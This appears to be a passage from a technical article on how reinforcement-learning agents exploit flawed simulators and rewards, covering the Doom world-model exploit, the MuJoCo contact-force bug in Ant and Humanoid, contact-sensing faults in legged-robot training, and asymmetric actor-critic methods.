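In another variant of the game, agents got around a rule about their own position. Three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and lost a point whenever they came too close to the wall after the preparation phase. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. When the researchers applied the penalty throughout the episode, the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers into the corner with a long box, though this took about twice as much training.

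### Fireballs that never form

In a physics engine, an object normally stays in the scene until some code removes it. A learned simulator, or *world model*, is a neural network that takes the current state or image and an action and predicts what comes next, so an object disappears if the prediction leaves it out.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built such a simulator for a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, which keeps a running memory of the game, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 parameters entirely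 on these predictions.

In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the policy moved in a way that extinguished it, which no movement can do in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why this was possible. The prediction network had learned from random play, so an unusual sequence of movements could lead to situations that were rare in its training data, where it predicted badly. The policy also received the network's memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Training could therefore find movements that pushed this memory towards values from which the network would predict no fireball.

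Their main remedy was to make the simulator more random. The prediction network doesn't output a single next state. It outputs a mixture of several bell curves, which can represent different possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, and the simulator draws the next state from this mixture. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each over 100 games:

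| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | n/a | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies were almost perfect in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the game. The reward code correctly counted the steps that the simulated player survived, so in the notation of the first section, $D$ is zero and the whole discrepancy is in $M$. At a temperature of 0.1, $M$ is 1,893 steps.

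The policy didn't need a trick to prevent fireballs at that temperature. The simulator almost never sampled the outcome in which a monster fires, so no fireballs formed whatever the player did. Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and makes tricks that rely on precisely steering the network's memory less reliable.

But a higher temperature doesn't make the predictions more accurate, and it has drawbacks. Fireballs move more erratically than in the game, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. At 1.30, the simulator had become so hard that the policy learned less. Scores in the simulator can't be used to choose the temperature, since they fall steadily down the table and the highest is at 0.10, the worst setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature because they could test policies in the actual game. Doing the same for a robot would mean trying out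 several policies on hardware.

### Rewards for states that could never occur

The Doom simulator had to predict only whether the player was dead. Most robot rewards depend on more detail, and a flawed simulator can produce scenes that the reward's designer never considered, such as one with half a cup. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, asked what reward such a scene should get.

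His example is a small video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10, and a hit in the centre of a target adds 20. The learned simulator predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the simulator draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. Data from the real game therefore can't determine the reward for this picture, and a hand-written reward function could give it any value and still be correct on every real screen. For planning, though, the best value is 20, since the picture stands for a hit in the centre.

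Talvitie turns this into a general result. Start the real game and the simulator in the same state and apply the same actions to both. At step $t$, the game is in state $s_t$ and the simulator in state $z_t$. Let $R$ be the real reward, $\hat R$ the reward function used in the simulator, and $\epsilon$ the average error in the return that the simulator predicts over $T$ steps. Then

$$\epsilon \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

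The predicted return is wrong by at most the discounted sum of the differences between the two rewards. This holds even if $z_t$ looks nothing like $s_t$. An earlier bound counted every wrong state as the largest possible reward error, and Talvitie proves that the new bound is at least as tight.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, a bullet hits the centre of a target at step 5, and the simulator draws its malformed explosion. A reward function that recognises only proper explosions returns 0, which adds $0.9^4 \times 20 \approx 13$ points to the bound. One that returns 20 for the malformed explosion adds nothing.

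This suggests training the reward function by running the game and the simulator side by side and labeling each simulated screen with the reward that the game gave at the same step. Talvitie tested this with a planner that tried each possible action in the simulator, followed by random moves. He compared three reward functions: one written by hand and correct on every real screen, one learned from real screens, and one learned from simulated screens with real rewards. He also trained one version of the simulator on real screens alone and another on both real screens and its own output.

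When the patch was too small, the planner failed with the hand-written reward, no matter how Talvitie had trained the simulator. It still did poorly with a reward learned from real screens. It performed about as well as a planner with a perfect simulator when the reward was learned from simulated screens and the simulator had also trained on its own output. Learned rewards also had an advantage when the patch was large enough for perfect predictions, because a simulator makes mistakes while it is still learning.

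This is only one toy game, and the proof requires a deterministic environment and a rollout policy that chooses actions without using the state, as a random policy does. The Doom policy chose its movements by reading the simulator's memory, so the bound does not cover a policy that searches for errors in this way. The guarantee on the final plan's quality is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it multiplies $\epsilon$ by 40 and adds the planner's own error. The result is more useful for deciding what to train than for guaranteeing performance.

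When a cup vanishes from the simulated scene, the method could give that scene whatever reward the real cup earned. But this works only if the remaining image contains some clue to the outcome. If the simulator deletes the cup both when the real one reaches the shelf and when it falls, the two scenes may look identical, and the reward function can at best give both an average reward.

### Disappearing objects in robot world models

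Robotics researchers now test policies and produce training data with much larger world models, many of which generate video from a robot's actions. Objects still vanish in generated video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a screen passes in front of three objects, which should still be there afterwards. The video generator Seedance 2.5 drew an oversized screen that didn't line up with the objects it was meant to hide. The paper concludes that the generator removes hidden objects and creates them again once the screen has gone. In *MemoBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in world models, disappearing objects were LingBot-World's second most common failure on synthetic scenes, after invented backgrounds. On real scenes, the model's most common failure was objects changing identity.

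These tests grade videos, so they don't show how much a vanished object would affect a robot's score. *RoboWorld* (2026) comes closer because it evaluates robot policies inside a world model. Its scenes are usually stable until the robot touches something, when the object may disintegrate or take on an unrealistic shape. The automatic judge detected the fault in the published examples, although a learned judge can make errors. Even when the judge detects the fault, a policy that grips a cup well loses its success if the cup falls apart in the simulation.

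The better measurements concern success and failure in general. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either an ordinary simulator or a real humanoid robot. In one test, they changed the scene slightly, for instance by moving a basket, until a policy that had been succeeding began to fail. On RoboTwin, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in the success rate, so a policy tested only in such a model would look more robust than it is. This result should be read with some caution because RoboTwin's released engine throws objects out of containers, and a world model would be right not to reproduce any reference failures caused by that.

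In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well world models recognise actions that fail. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO and altered the robot's actions from some point onwards, for example by weakening its grip or making it let go too early. They ran each altered sequence in the ordinary simulator to see whether it still succeeded, then scored it with Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts actions, images and the value of the outcome. After further training on the official data, the model gave a value above 0.5 to 80% of the 484 failures on one group of tasks, but to only 69% of the 1,196 successes. Rewarding a policy with these values would give it no incentive to keep hold of an object.

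### Retraining on the policy's own data

A common proposal for closing such gaps is to train the world model on what the policy actually does. An exploit works because it leads to situations that are missing from the training data. Running the policy in the real environment records what happens in those situations, and the next version of the model can learn from it. In Doom, the recordings would show fireballs that keep coming despite the policy's special movements. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly collecting data with the policy and retraining both the model and the policy. But one round was enough for their tasks, so they didn't test whether repetition removes exploits. More data also seems unlikely to fix the failure at a temperature of 0.1, where the simulator could represent fireballs but almost never produced them.

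Talvitie's experiment is a more direct test, because his algorithms collected new data with the current planner in every round. Even so, when the simulator's patch was too small to predict the explosion, the planner kept failing with the hand-written reward. Changing the reward function to suit the simulator's errors helped. Retraining can correct a model only where the model can represent the truth. Today's video models are far more flexible than a small-patch predictor, so this objection may apply less to them.

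In recent work on robots, Xu and colleagues retrained Cosmos Policy on altered demonstrations, including the failures and the sequences that still succeeded. The share of failures that received a value above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. They also retrained a video model and, in two small evaluations on a real robot arm, checked whether its predictions for failed attempts looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. The number that looked more like a success fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

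However, the altered demonstrations worked much better than the policy's own failures. Xu and colleagues compared the two using the same number of failures per task, the same successful examples and the same amount of training. On average, the model valued successes 0.124 higher than failures with altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher with fresh failures from the policy. A likely reason is that an altered demonstration begins in the same way as a successful one, so the model has to use the actions to tell them apart. A policy's own failure may have no matching success. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it used one batch of failures instead of many rounds, and the policy hadn't trained to exploit the model.

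Retraining also had side effects. In the best of the four runs, the model wrongly marked 38% of successes as failures, up from 31%. Retraining changed almost nothing on LIBERO-10, a set of tasks for which it included no altered demonstrations. The model gave a low value to nearly every failure on those tasks, but also to 99% of the successes. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, retraining on failed grasps made the model better at recognising failures but worse at acting. It opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and recovered to 26 only after four times as much training.

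## Contact forces the simulator failed to report

A simulator can also compute the motion correctly but pass the wrong contact forces to the reward code. In Ant and Humanoid, two standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, every contact force read zero for several years. In simulated walking robots, the fault is intermittent, and the simulator sometimes reports no contact when a foot is on the ground.

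### The contact cost in Ant

Ant is a four-legged robot that has to run in a straight line. It comes with Gymnasium, a library of training environments that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI's Gym. According to Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the reward at each policy step is

$$c_t = h_t + \dot{x}_t - 0.5\,\|a_t\|^2 - 0.0005\,\|\mathrm{clip}(F_t,-1,1)\|^2$$

Here $h_t$ is 1 while the robot is "healthy" (its torso is between 0.2 and 1 m above the ground), $\dot{x}_t$ is its forward speed in metres per second, and $a_t$ holds the torques at its eight joints. $F_t$ is an array of external forces, with six numbers for each body part that give the force along each of three axes and the torque around each. The last term is the contact cost, which should discourage the robot from hitting things hard.

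The contact cost is small. In older versions the array has 84 numbers, six for each of 14 bodies, but one of the bodies is the ground, whose entries are always zero. The other 78 numbers can reduce the reward by at most 0.039 points per step. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, that is at most 39 points, compared with the 1,000 points earned for staying healthy.

The clipping also makes the contact cost a poor measure of impact. The ant weighs 911 g, or about 8.9 newtons, so each foot carries roughly 2.2 newtons when the robot stands still. This already exceeds the clipping limit of 1, so a hard landing adds nothing to the vertical part of the cost. In practice, the term slightly penalizes the robot for touching the ground at all.

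The contact cost has more effect in Humanoid, a two-legged runner. Version 3 of its code multiplies the sum of the squared forces by $5\times10^{-7}$, without clipping the individual forces, and caps the result at 10 points per step. A single impact of 2,000 newtons therefore subtracts 2 points from the reward, compared with the 5 points earned per step for staying upright.

### An optimisation in MuJoCo 2.0

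Both benchmarks run on MuJoCo, whose solver computes the force at each contact. A separate function, `mj_rnePostConstraint`, adds up these forces for each body and writes the totals to the array that Ant reads.

Up to version 1.5, MuJoCo called this function at every step. Version 2.0, released in October 2018, called it only when the model contained a force-related sensor that needed the results, according to the change list in an archived copy of *mujoco.org*. Users who wanted the array without such a sensor could call the function themselves. The release also made large models up to 40% faster, partly by skipping unneeded computations.

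The benchmark code needed this array but read it directly instead of through a sensor, so from version 2.0 on, the array kept its initial zeros. The ant stood, ran and fell as before. Only code that read the array could be affected, and it didn't crash because zeros are valid numbers.

In the notation of the first section, the motion error $M$ is zero and the reward error $D$ is the missing contact cost. For Ant, $D$ is between 0 and 39 points per episode, so the fault can reverse the order of two policies only if their scores are within 39 points of each other. *Mujoco (gym)*, from the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of such benchmarks at once, lists Ant's reward threshold as 6,000 points, so the missing penalty is less than 1% of a good score.

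The robot's observations lost much more. Ant's policy received 111 numbers, of which 27 described positions and velocities and the other 84 were the same external forces, so three quarters of the observation was now a constant zero. Neither the reward code nor the policy received the contact forces. Restoring only the penalty would have made the contacts unsensed events, though joint movements could still have given the policy indirect evidence of many of them.

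Constant zeros do little harm to a neural network. Each input is multiplied by a weight, so a zero adds nothing to the output, and training never adjusts that weight. A network with 111 inputs, 84 of them always zero, behaves like one with 27, which is probably why so few people noticed. Problems would arise if someone trained a policy on MuJoCo 2.0 and then ran it on 1.5, because those 84 inputs would then carry real readings, multiplied by weights that still had their random starting values.

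Humanoid lost a smaller share of its observation. In the current version, the parts listed by the Farama Foundation add up to 348 numbers, of which 78 are external forces.

### Bug reports from 2019 to 2022

In 2019, a user named pratikac pointed out on GitHub, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the last 84 entries of the observation were always zero even though the ant was touching the ground. Others confirmed the same for Humanoid and noted that the reward had changed as well. The maintainers saw no compelling reason to upgrade, so they stayed with the older MuJoCo. Anyone who followed their recommendation to use the older version avoided the problem, but people went on using MuJoCo 2. When a second user asked why Humanoid's observations were mostly zeros, in *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a maintainer closed that thread too, and a commenter objected that contact forces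 were part of the reward.

In practice, many people were running Gym with MuJoCo 2 and getting incorrect results, so a contributor to mujoco-py, the Python wrapper that Gym used, proposed a fix in the wrapper. *Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext* would have made mujoco-py fill the array automatically.

The fault was still there in February 2022, when JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran Ant for 10 million steps with random actions on MuJoCo 2.1.0 and saw only zero contact forces. By then the official advice was inconsistent, because the bug threads recommended a MuJoCo version older than 2.0 while the installation instructions called for 2.1.

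JamesKCS repeated the test on MuJoCo 1.5 for a million steps, and this time the forces covered the whole range from −1 to 1. Even in this working version, 30 of the 84 entries stayed at zero, those for the ground and the uppermost segment of each leg. So a zero in this array isn't suspicious in itself, and a user who checked only a few entries could easily have missed the problem. Since the other 54 entries stayed between −1 and 1, the contact cost in that run can't have exceeded 0.027 per step.

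### The experiment behind version 4

Gym's developers repaired the array in version 4 of the benchmarks, which switched to the new Python bindings for MuJoCo and called the missing function after every policy step. They also made contact forces optional and turned them off by default. They justified this in the documentation with an experiment in which training with contact forces could perform worse than without them.

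In late 2022, a user named Kallinteris-Andreas objected that the experiment had compared two different tasks. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* preserves a copy of the original thread. Turning on a single setting, `use_contact_forces`, both added 84 numbers to the policy's observation and subtracted the contact cost from its reward.

A lower score with the setting on could then have three causes. The robot might run exactly as before but have the contact cost deducted from its score. It might run more slowly to touch the ground less. Or the extra inputs might make learning harder, which is what the developers had concluded. Deductions alone can explain a gap of up to 39 points, but separating the other two causes would require training a third group that receives the forces as inputs without having the contact cost deducted.

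Rodrigo de Lazcano, one of the maintainers, agreed on 15 December 2022 that the original justification was wrong and offered to run the proper experiments. Another maintainer suggested adding a note to the documentation to avoid needing a version 5. One edition of the documentation, Gym's *Ant*, gives the size of version 4's observation as 27 at the top of the page, but then describes 111 entries and a reward that includes the contact cost. Someone who read only the reward section would have thought their robot was penalized for collisions.

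### Version 5 and the comparison of scores

The developers made a version 5 after all, and released it with Gymnasium 1.0. The reward now always includes the contact cost. One setting controls its weight and another controls whether the policy observes the forces, so the missing experiment is easy to run. The developers also removed the ground's six entries, which were always zero. The Farama Foundation reports in its announcement that the smaller observations make training with one common implementation 5 to 7% faster. This is the clearest figure from the episode, but it doesn't measure whether observing contact forces helps the policy.

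"Ant" can therefore mean any of five tasks:

| Version | Contact forces in the observation | Contact cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3, with MuJoCo 1.5 | 84 entries, working | Yes |
| 2 or 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 84 entries, all zero | In the formula, but always 0 |
| 4, default | None | No |
| 4, with contact forces turned on | 84 entries, working | Yes |
| 5, default | 78 entries, working | Yes |

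The top two rows share a version number, so readers can't tell which one applies to a paper that gives its environment as "Ant-v2" or "Ant-v3" unless the paper also gives the version of MuJoCo. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* advises that results from versions 2 and 3 can be compared with version 4 on most of the benchmarks but not on Ant or Humanoid, and that versions 4 and 5 differ in many ways. One difference is in the reward for staying healthy, which version 4 also gave to unhealthy robots.

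Other libraries have their own variants. EnvPool's version 3 keeps the 111 entries. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* turns contact forces off by default, as in Gym's version 4, but still lists a weight for the contact cost.

In a 2019 discussion on GitHub, one user asked whether papers that used MuJoCo 2.0 could still be trusted. Another replied that comparing their results with those from older versions was pointless, but that comparisons between methods on the same version were as valid as ever. It seems right that neither algorithm had an advantage if both trained without contact forces, but the same algorithm might not win with those forces restored. An algorithm that copes badly with large observations would have looked better than it should have when 84 of the 111 entries were effectively absent. The papers most likely to be affected are those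 that compared their own new runs with a competitor's score copied from an earlier publication.

The original problem can still affect anyone who writes a new environment. According to MuJoCo's current documentation, the engine calls `mj_rnePostConstraint` only if a sensor requires it, as it did in 2018. If a model has no such sensor, a reward that reads the external-force array will get zeros unless the programmer calls the function.

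### Paying a robot for the time its feet spend in the air

A contact force that always reads zero is easy to find once somebody checks. Simulators that train walking robots on graphics processors have had a less regular fault, which affects a reward for taking proper steps.

A robot that earns reward only for moving at the commanded speed often learns to shuffle, with quick, tiny steps that barely lift its feet. To prevent this, many training programs add an *air-time reward*. A well-known version comes from legged_gym, a codebase from ETH Zurich that runs on Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's earlier GPU simulator. Whenever a foot lands, it pays

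$$\text{reward} = \sum_{i} (T_i - 0.5)\, L_i$$

where $T_i$ is how long foot $i$ has been in the air, in seconds, and $L_i$ is 1 if that foot has just landed and 0 otherwise. A step longer than half a second earns something and a shorter one costs something. The program pays this only if the robot has been told to move.

The program has to infer from the contact report that a foot has just landed, because no variable in the simulator records it. It reads the vertical force on each foot once per policy step, every 20 ms, and treats anything over 1 newton as contact. While there is no contact, a counter goes up by 0.02 s per step. When contact returns, the program gives the reward and resets the counter to zero.

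This depends on every contact force reading being correct. According to the codebase's list of known issues, the net contact forces are unreliable when Isaac Gym runs on a graphics processor with triangle-mesh terrain. These meshes are often used for stairs and rough ground, so the fault affects terrain where a robot needs careful footwork. The suggested workaround is to put force sensors on the feet. They shouldn't go on every link of the leg, since each sensor also picks up forces passed along from neighbouring links.

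The program counts a missing force reading as a step. If the force on a standing foot reads zero once, the counter starts. At the next reading, the program registers a landing after 0.04 s in the air and subtracts 0.46 points. This is a large penalty for standing still, since the main reward, for following the commanded speed, is at most 1 point per policy step on the same scale.

### What a one-step filter corrects

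The authors of legged_gym knew about this and added a filter. It counts a foot as touching the ground if the force shows contact either now or at the previous policy step. Suppose a foot has been in the air for 30 policy steps (0.6 s), lands at step 31 and then stays on the ground, while its contact report flickers:

| Policy step | Contact reported | Correct reward | Without filter | With filter |
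|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Yes | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| 32 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | Yes | 0 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 34 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | Yes | 0 | −0.44 | −0.46 |
| Total | | +0.10 | −0.78 | −0.36 |

The filter bridges the single gap at step 32 but not the double gap at steps 34 and 35. It also corrects a small error in the first row. The program makes each step slightly too long by adding 0.02 s to the counter at landing, and the filter cancels this error by starting the counter 0.02 s late.

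How much the filter helps depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose each reading of a standing foot has a 2% chance of failing, and the foot stands for 30 readings per stride. Without the filter, the robot loses about 0.28 points per stride to imaginary landings, nearly three times what it earns for a good step of 0.6 s. The loss grows with the time the foot spends on the ground, so training would favour keeping the feet up. With the filter, an imaginary landing requires two failures in a row, and the loss falls to about 0.005 points if failures are independent. But they may well not be. If a reading fails because of where the foot is resting on the mesh, the next one will probably fail too, since the foot is still there 20 ms later.

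The filter also hides some real events. A foot that lifts for a single policy step and comes straight down again counts as never having left the ground. Without the filter, each such tap would be penalized 0.46 points, so the filter removes the penalty for the fastest kind of shuffling. The filter also can't correct a contact reported by mistake in the middle of a swing. The false contact splits one good step into two short ones, and the filter makes the second look another 0.02 s shorter.

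Faulty reports can also make the reward too high. Suppose a foot swings for 0.3 s, touches down for 0.1 s and swings for another 0.3 s. The robot should lose 0.2 points for each of the two short steps. If the report misses the brief touchdown, the filtered counter reads 0.7 s at the next landing, and the robot gains 0.2 points for what looks like one long stride. If a policy found a way to land without the contact being reported, training would reinforce that behavior.

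Isaac Lab, which replaced Isaac Gym, measures air time differently. In its 2025 releases, the contact sensor updates its own counters at every physics step, and the standard air-time reward reads those counters without a filter. This makes the timing more precise, but if a standing foot's contact force goes unreported for one 5 ms physics step, the foot now registers as landing after 0.01 s in the air, which lowers the reward by 0.49 points before weighting. The design therefore works well only if the physics engine reports contacts accurately. A user can do a first check of those reports by standing a robot still on the mesh terrain and seeing whether the forces on its feet add up to its weight at every step.

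### Impacts between two readings

Even when the contact report is perfect, code that reads it once per policy step can miss a brief knock, as with the arm and the cup. The reward code in legged_gym reads the forces after the last of four physics steps, so it catches a shin's 5 ms knock against a stair only about one time in four. Every version of Ant has the same limitation, including those with a working array, because the code reads the forces once every five physics steps.

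Making the penalty four times as large would correct its average only if impacts fell at random moments, and it would make the signal noisier. Impacts may instead tend to come at a certain point in the cycle, because the policy's actions follow the same 20 ms rhythm as the readings. A policy that happens to bring the foot down on the stair just after a reading receives no penalty, so training will favour it over one that does so just before. Learning to time every footfall to within 5 ms seems unlikely on rough terrain but quite possible on flat ground with a regular gait.

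Isaac Lab's contact sensor can keep a short history of forces, and the penalty for unwanted contacts uses the largest force in that history. In the standard walking task of the 2025 releases, the history holds three readings but each policy step contains four physics steps, so the penalty misses an impact that occurs only in the first physics step. Setting the history length to four fixes this.

### Full contact buffers

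A simulator running on a graphics processor usually reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts before training starts. In PhysX, all the parallel environments share this memory. If they produce more contacts than fit, the engine prints an error that gives the required size and warns that the simulation will miss interactions, but training continues.

A contact that doesn't fit into the buffer has worse consequences than a force that reads zero. In Ant, contacts held the feet up even though the reward code didn't register them. A contact left out of the buffer may never reach the solver, so nothing holds the foot up, and it sinks into the floor or passes through a step. The reward code then correctly scores the stumble caused by this false event.

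In Isaac Lab's 2025 releases, the default buffer for contact patches (groups of contact points on the same pair of surfaces) holds 163,840 entries, or 40 per robot in a simulation of 4,096 robots. A four-legged robot needs only a few patches while walking but many more when it has collapsed with its legs folded under it, as nearly all of them do at the start of training. Objects built from many convex pieces, like RoboTwin's basket, also fill the buffer quickly.

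Because the environments share the buffer, a robot can lose its footing when thousands of others fall over at once. The robot's task is then no longer a Markov decision process, because what happens next depends partly on robots in other environments. The policy can't observe this or learn to avoid it. The problem tends to disappear as the robots learn to stay upright, so a clean evaluation at the end doesn't prove that the early training was sound.

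Changing engines doesn't remove the limit. Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research announced in 2025, can use a GPU version of MuJoCo called MuJoCo Warp as its solver, which also requires the user to set the maximum number of contacts in advance. The error message is easy to miss among thousands of lines of training output, so it is safer for the program to stop when the error occurs than to only print the message.

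## Penalties for contacts the robot cannot sense

A robot can lose points for events it cannot sense, even when contact reports are accurate. A typical case is a legged robot that walks without cameras and loses points whenever its shank hits the edge of a step.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a blind robot of this kind, the four-legged ANYmal. Its policy received joint measurements and estimates of the body's orientation and speed, but nothing from cameras or touch sensors. At each policy step, the reward included up to 0.05 points for moving in the commanded direction, a deduction of 0.02 points for each contact between the terrain and any part except the feet, to protect the hardware, and up to 0.01 points for swinging the feet higher than the surrounding ground. The last two terms depend on shank contacts and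 ground heights, which the finished robot cannot measure.

### Why only the average penalty counts

Since a policy has to treat states with the same observations alike, only the average penalty over those states affects what it learns. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, write this average as

$$R(h,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid h)\,R(s,a)$$

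where $h$ is the history of past observations and actions, $a$ is the next action, and $b(s \mid h)$ is the probability of state $s$ given that history. For a robot that acts on its history, $R(h,a)$ is effectively the reward function, whatever the code computes from the state.

Suppose that hitting a step costs 5 points and lifting the leg high enough to clear one costs 1 point in energy and speed. These numbers are invented. A robot that can see steps lifts its leg only when there is one. A blind robot without memory has to choose a single habit:

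| Strides with a step | Never lift | Always lift | Best blind habit | Robot that sees steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1 | Always lift, costing 1 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | Either, costing 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | Never lift, costing 0.5 | 0.1 |

When 30% of strides meet a step, the blind robot lifts its feet high in every stride, and seven in ten of those lifts are unnecessary. When 10% do, it never lifts them high and hits every step. Lifting high in some strides at random earns an average reward between those of the two habits, so it doesn't help. As with the arm and the bottle, a larger penalty can only switch the robot from one habit to the other.

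The robot may also stand still. If each stride earns 0.9 points for progress and 30% of strides have a step, the best blind gait loses a net 0.1 points per stride, while standing still loses nothing. A robot that sees the steps would gain a net 0.6 points per stride and keep walking.

Lee and colleagues describe mild overcaution in their own robot, whose gait they call "fairly conservative" because the robot has to feel out the ground with its body. They also note that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to.

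### Remembering the last step

A blind robot can use memory to reduce its penalties if steps come in groups. Suppose that 100 strides include two flights of five steps each, and that hitting a step disturbs the leg enough to show up in the joint measurements. Without memory, the robot hits all ten steps and loses 50 points. With memory, it hits the first step of each flight (10 points), lifts its leg for the other eight (8 points), and lifts once more after each flight before finding that the ground is level (2 points). Its average penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.2 points per stride, close to the 0.1 of a robot that can see. Memory does not help with isolated steps, however, because the robot detects each one only by hitting it.

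Lee and colleagues tested memory by giving the policy between 20 ms and 2 s of past measurements. Longer memory made little difference on smooth slopes but let the robot climb higher steps. Policies with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached a step. Memory should matter most at that point, because the front legs have already touched the step.

The policy with 2 s of memory also developed a reflex that nobody had programmed. When a front foot caught on a 16.8 cm step, the robot raised that foot higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm for the left foot compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. It also reacted when an obstacle hit the middle of its shin, so a policy can respond to a contact that no sensor reports directly. To check what the policy had stored, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the terrain from the policy's internal values. After the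 collision, this network's estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose.

Other robots follow an explicit rule for responding to contacts. *CTBC* (2025) describes a blind two-legged robot on wheels that starts a prepared leg-lifting movement when it detects contact with a step. With this movement but no contact trigger, the robot lifted its legs repeatedly regardless of the terrain, and its success rate on 20 cm steps fell to 2%.

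### Giving the critic the missing information

Memory is hard to train when penalties seem to arrive at random. One remedy is to give the missing information to the critic, which is used only during training. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this method to robot learning in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). They stored the full state and a camera image for each moment of simulated practice. The critic learned from the states, while the policy (the "actor") received only the images and learned to choose actions that the critic rated highly. The policies, trained without any real-world data, controlled a real robot arm to pick up, push and move blocks.

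In the example of the steps, suppose that 30% of strides have a step and that the robot currently lifts its leg in half of its strides at random. Many training algorithms use the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it turned out than the critic had predicted. One critic knows only the robot's observations and predicts a loss of 1.25 points for every stride. The other also knows the terrain and predicts a loss of 3 points when there is a step and 0.5 when there isn't. Their advantages are:

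| Stride | Critic without terrain | Critic with terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts, step ahead | +0.25 | +2 |
| Lifts, no step | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't lift, hits step | −3.75 | −2 |
| Doesn't lift, no step | +1.25 | +0.5 |

Both critics give the same average advantages when weighted by how often steps occur, +0.25 for lifting and −0.25 for not lifting, so the blind robot learns to lift its leg every time with either one. But for a policy that consists of a single probability of lifting, the critic that receives terrain data halves the variance of the updates at this point in training, so half as many strides give an equally reliable estimate.

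Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*. If the critic receives any signal that depends on the state, such as a flag for shank contact, in addition to the policy's history, the policy's updates are on average exactly the same as with an ideal critic that receives only the history. The extra signal can make training faster or more stable, but the best policy is still the best blind policy. In the example, the robot loses at least 1 point per stride at 30% with any critic, unless its history contains some clue about the next step.

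### Why the critic also needs the robot's history

Pinto and colleagues gave their critic the full state of the simulated scene but not the policy's history, so the critic lacked what the robot remembered. For example, two robots may be in the same pose in front of the same step. One has just hit a step and will lift its leg, for a penalty of 1 point. The other has hit nothing and will walk into the step, for a penalty of 5. A critic that receives only the state must give both the same value, perhaps −3, so it undervalues the memory that lets the first robot avoid a second strike.

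Baisero and Amato show that this is a general problem. When a policy uses its history, the value of a state alone isn't even well defined, because it depends on how likely each possible history is, and histories of different lengths have no common probability distribution. Where the value can be defined, it is usually biased, meaning that its average over the states compatible with a history differs from the true value of that history. A critic $V(h,s)$ that receives both history and state avoids this, since

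$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big]$$

One study compared critics on eight navigation tasks that require an agent to gather and remember information. In one task, which has two versions, the agent stands at a fork between heaven and hell and can find out which way to go only by visiting a priest. The state-only critic assigned the same value whether or not the agent had made the visit. Only agents trained with a critic that used both history and state learned to solve either version. Across the eight tasks, agents trained with the state-only critic were competitive on one, failed completely on four, and settled on mediocre behaviour on two, while on the last their performance collapsed during training.

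These results are consistent with the success of Pinto and colleagues. Baisero and Amato point out that the images in that work showed practically the whole workspace, so the policy lacked very little information. Baisero and Amato expect a state-only critic to help whenever a task is close to fully observable. For a blind robot on stairs, it is safer to give the critic the policy's memory as well as the state.

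More recent theory explains why the combined critic learns better. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) derive upper limits on the critic's error after a given amount of training in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. If the critic receives only the robot's memory, the limit includes a term for *aliasing*, which occurs when different situations leave the memory in the same condition. This term disappears when the critic also receives the state, but a different error term, from approximating the policy's update, can grow. The proof assumes linear critics and a fixed memory, so it supports the method but does not predict how much a neural network would gain.

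### Learning from a teacher that knows the terrain

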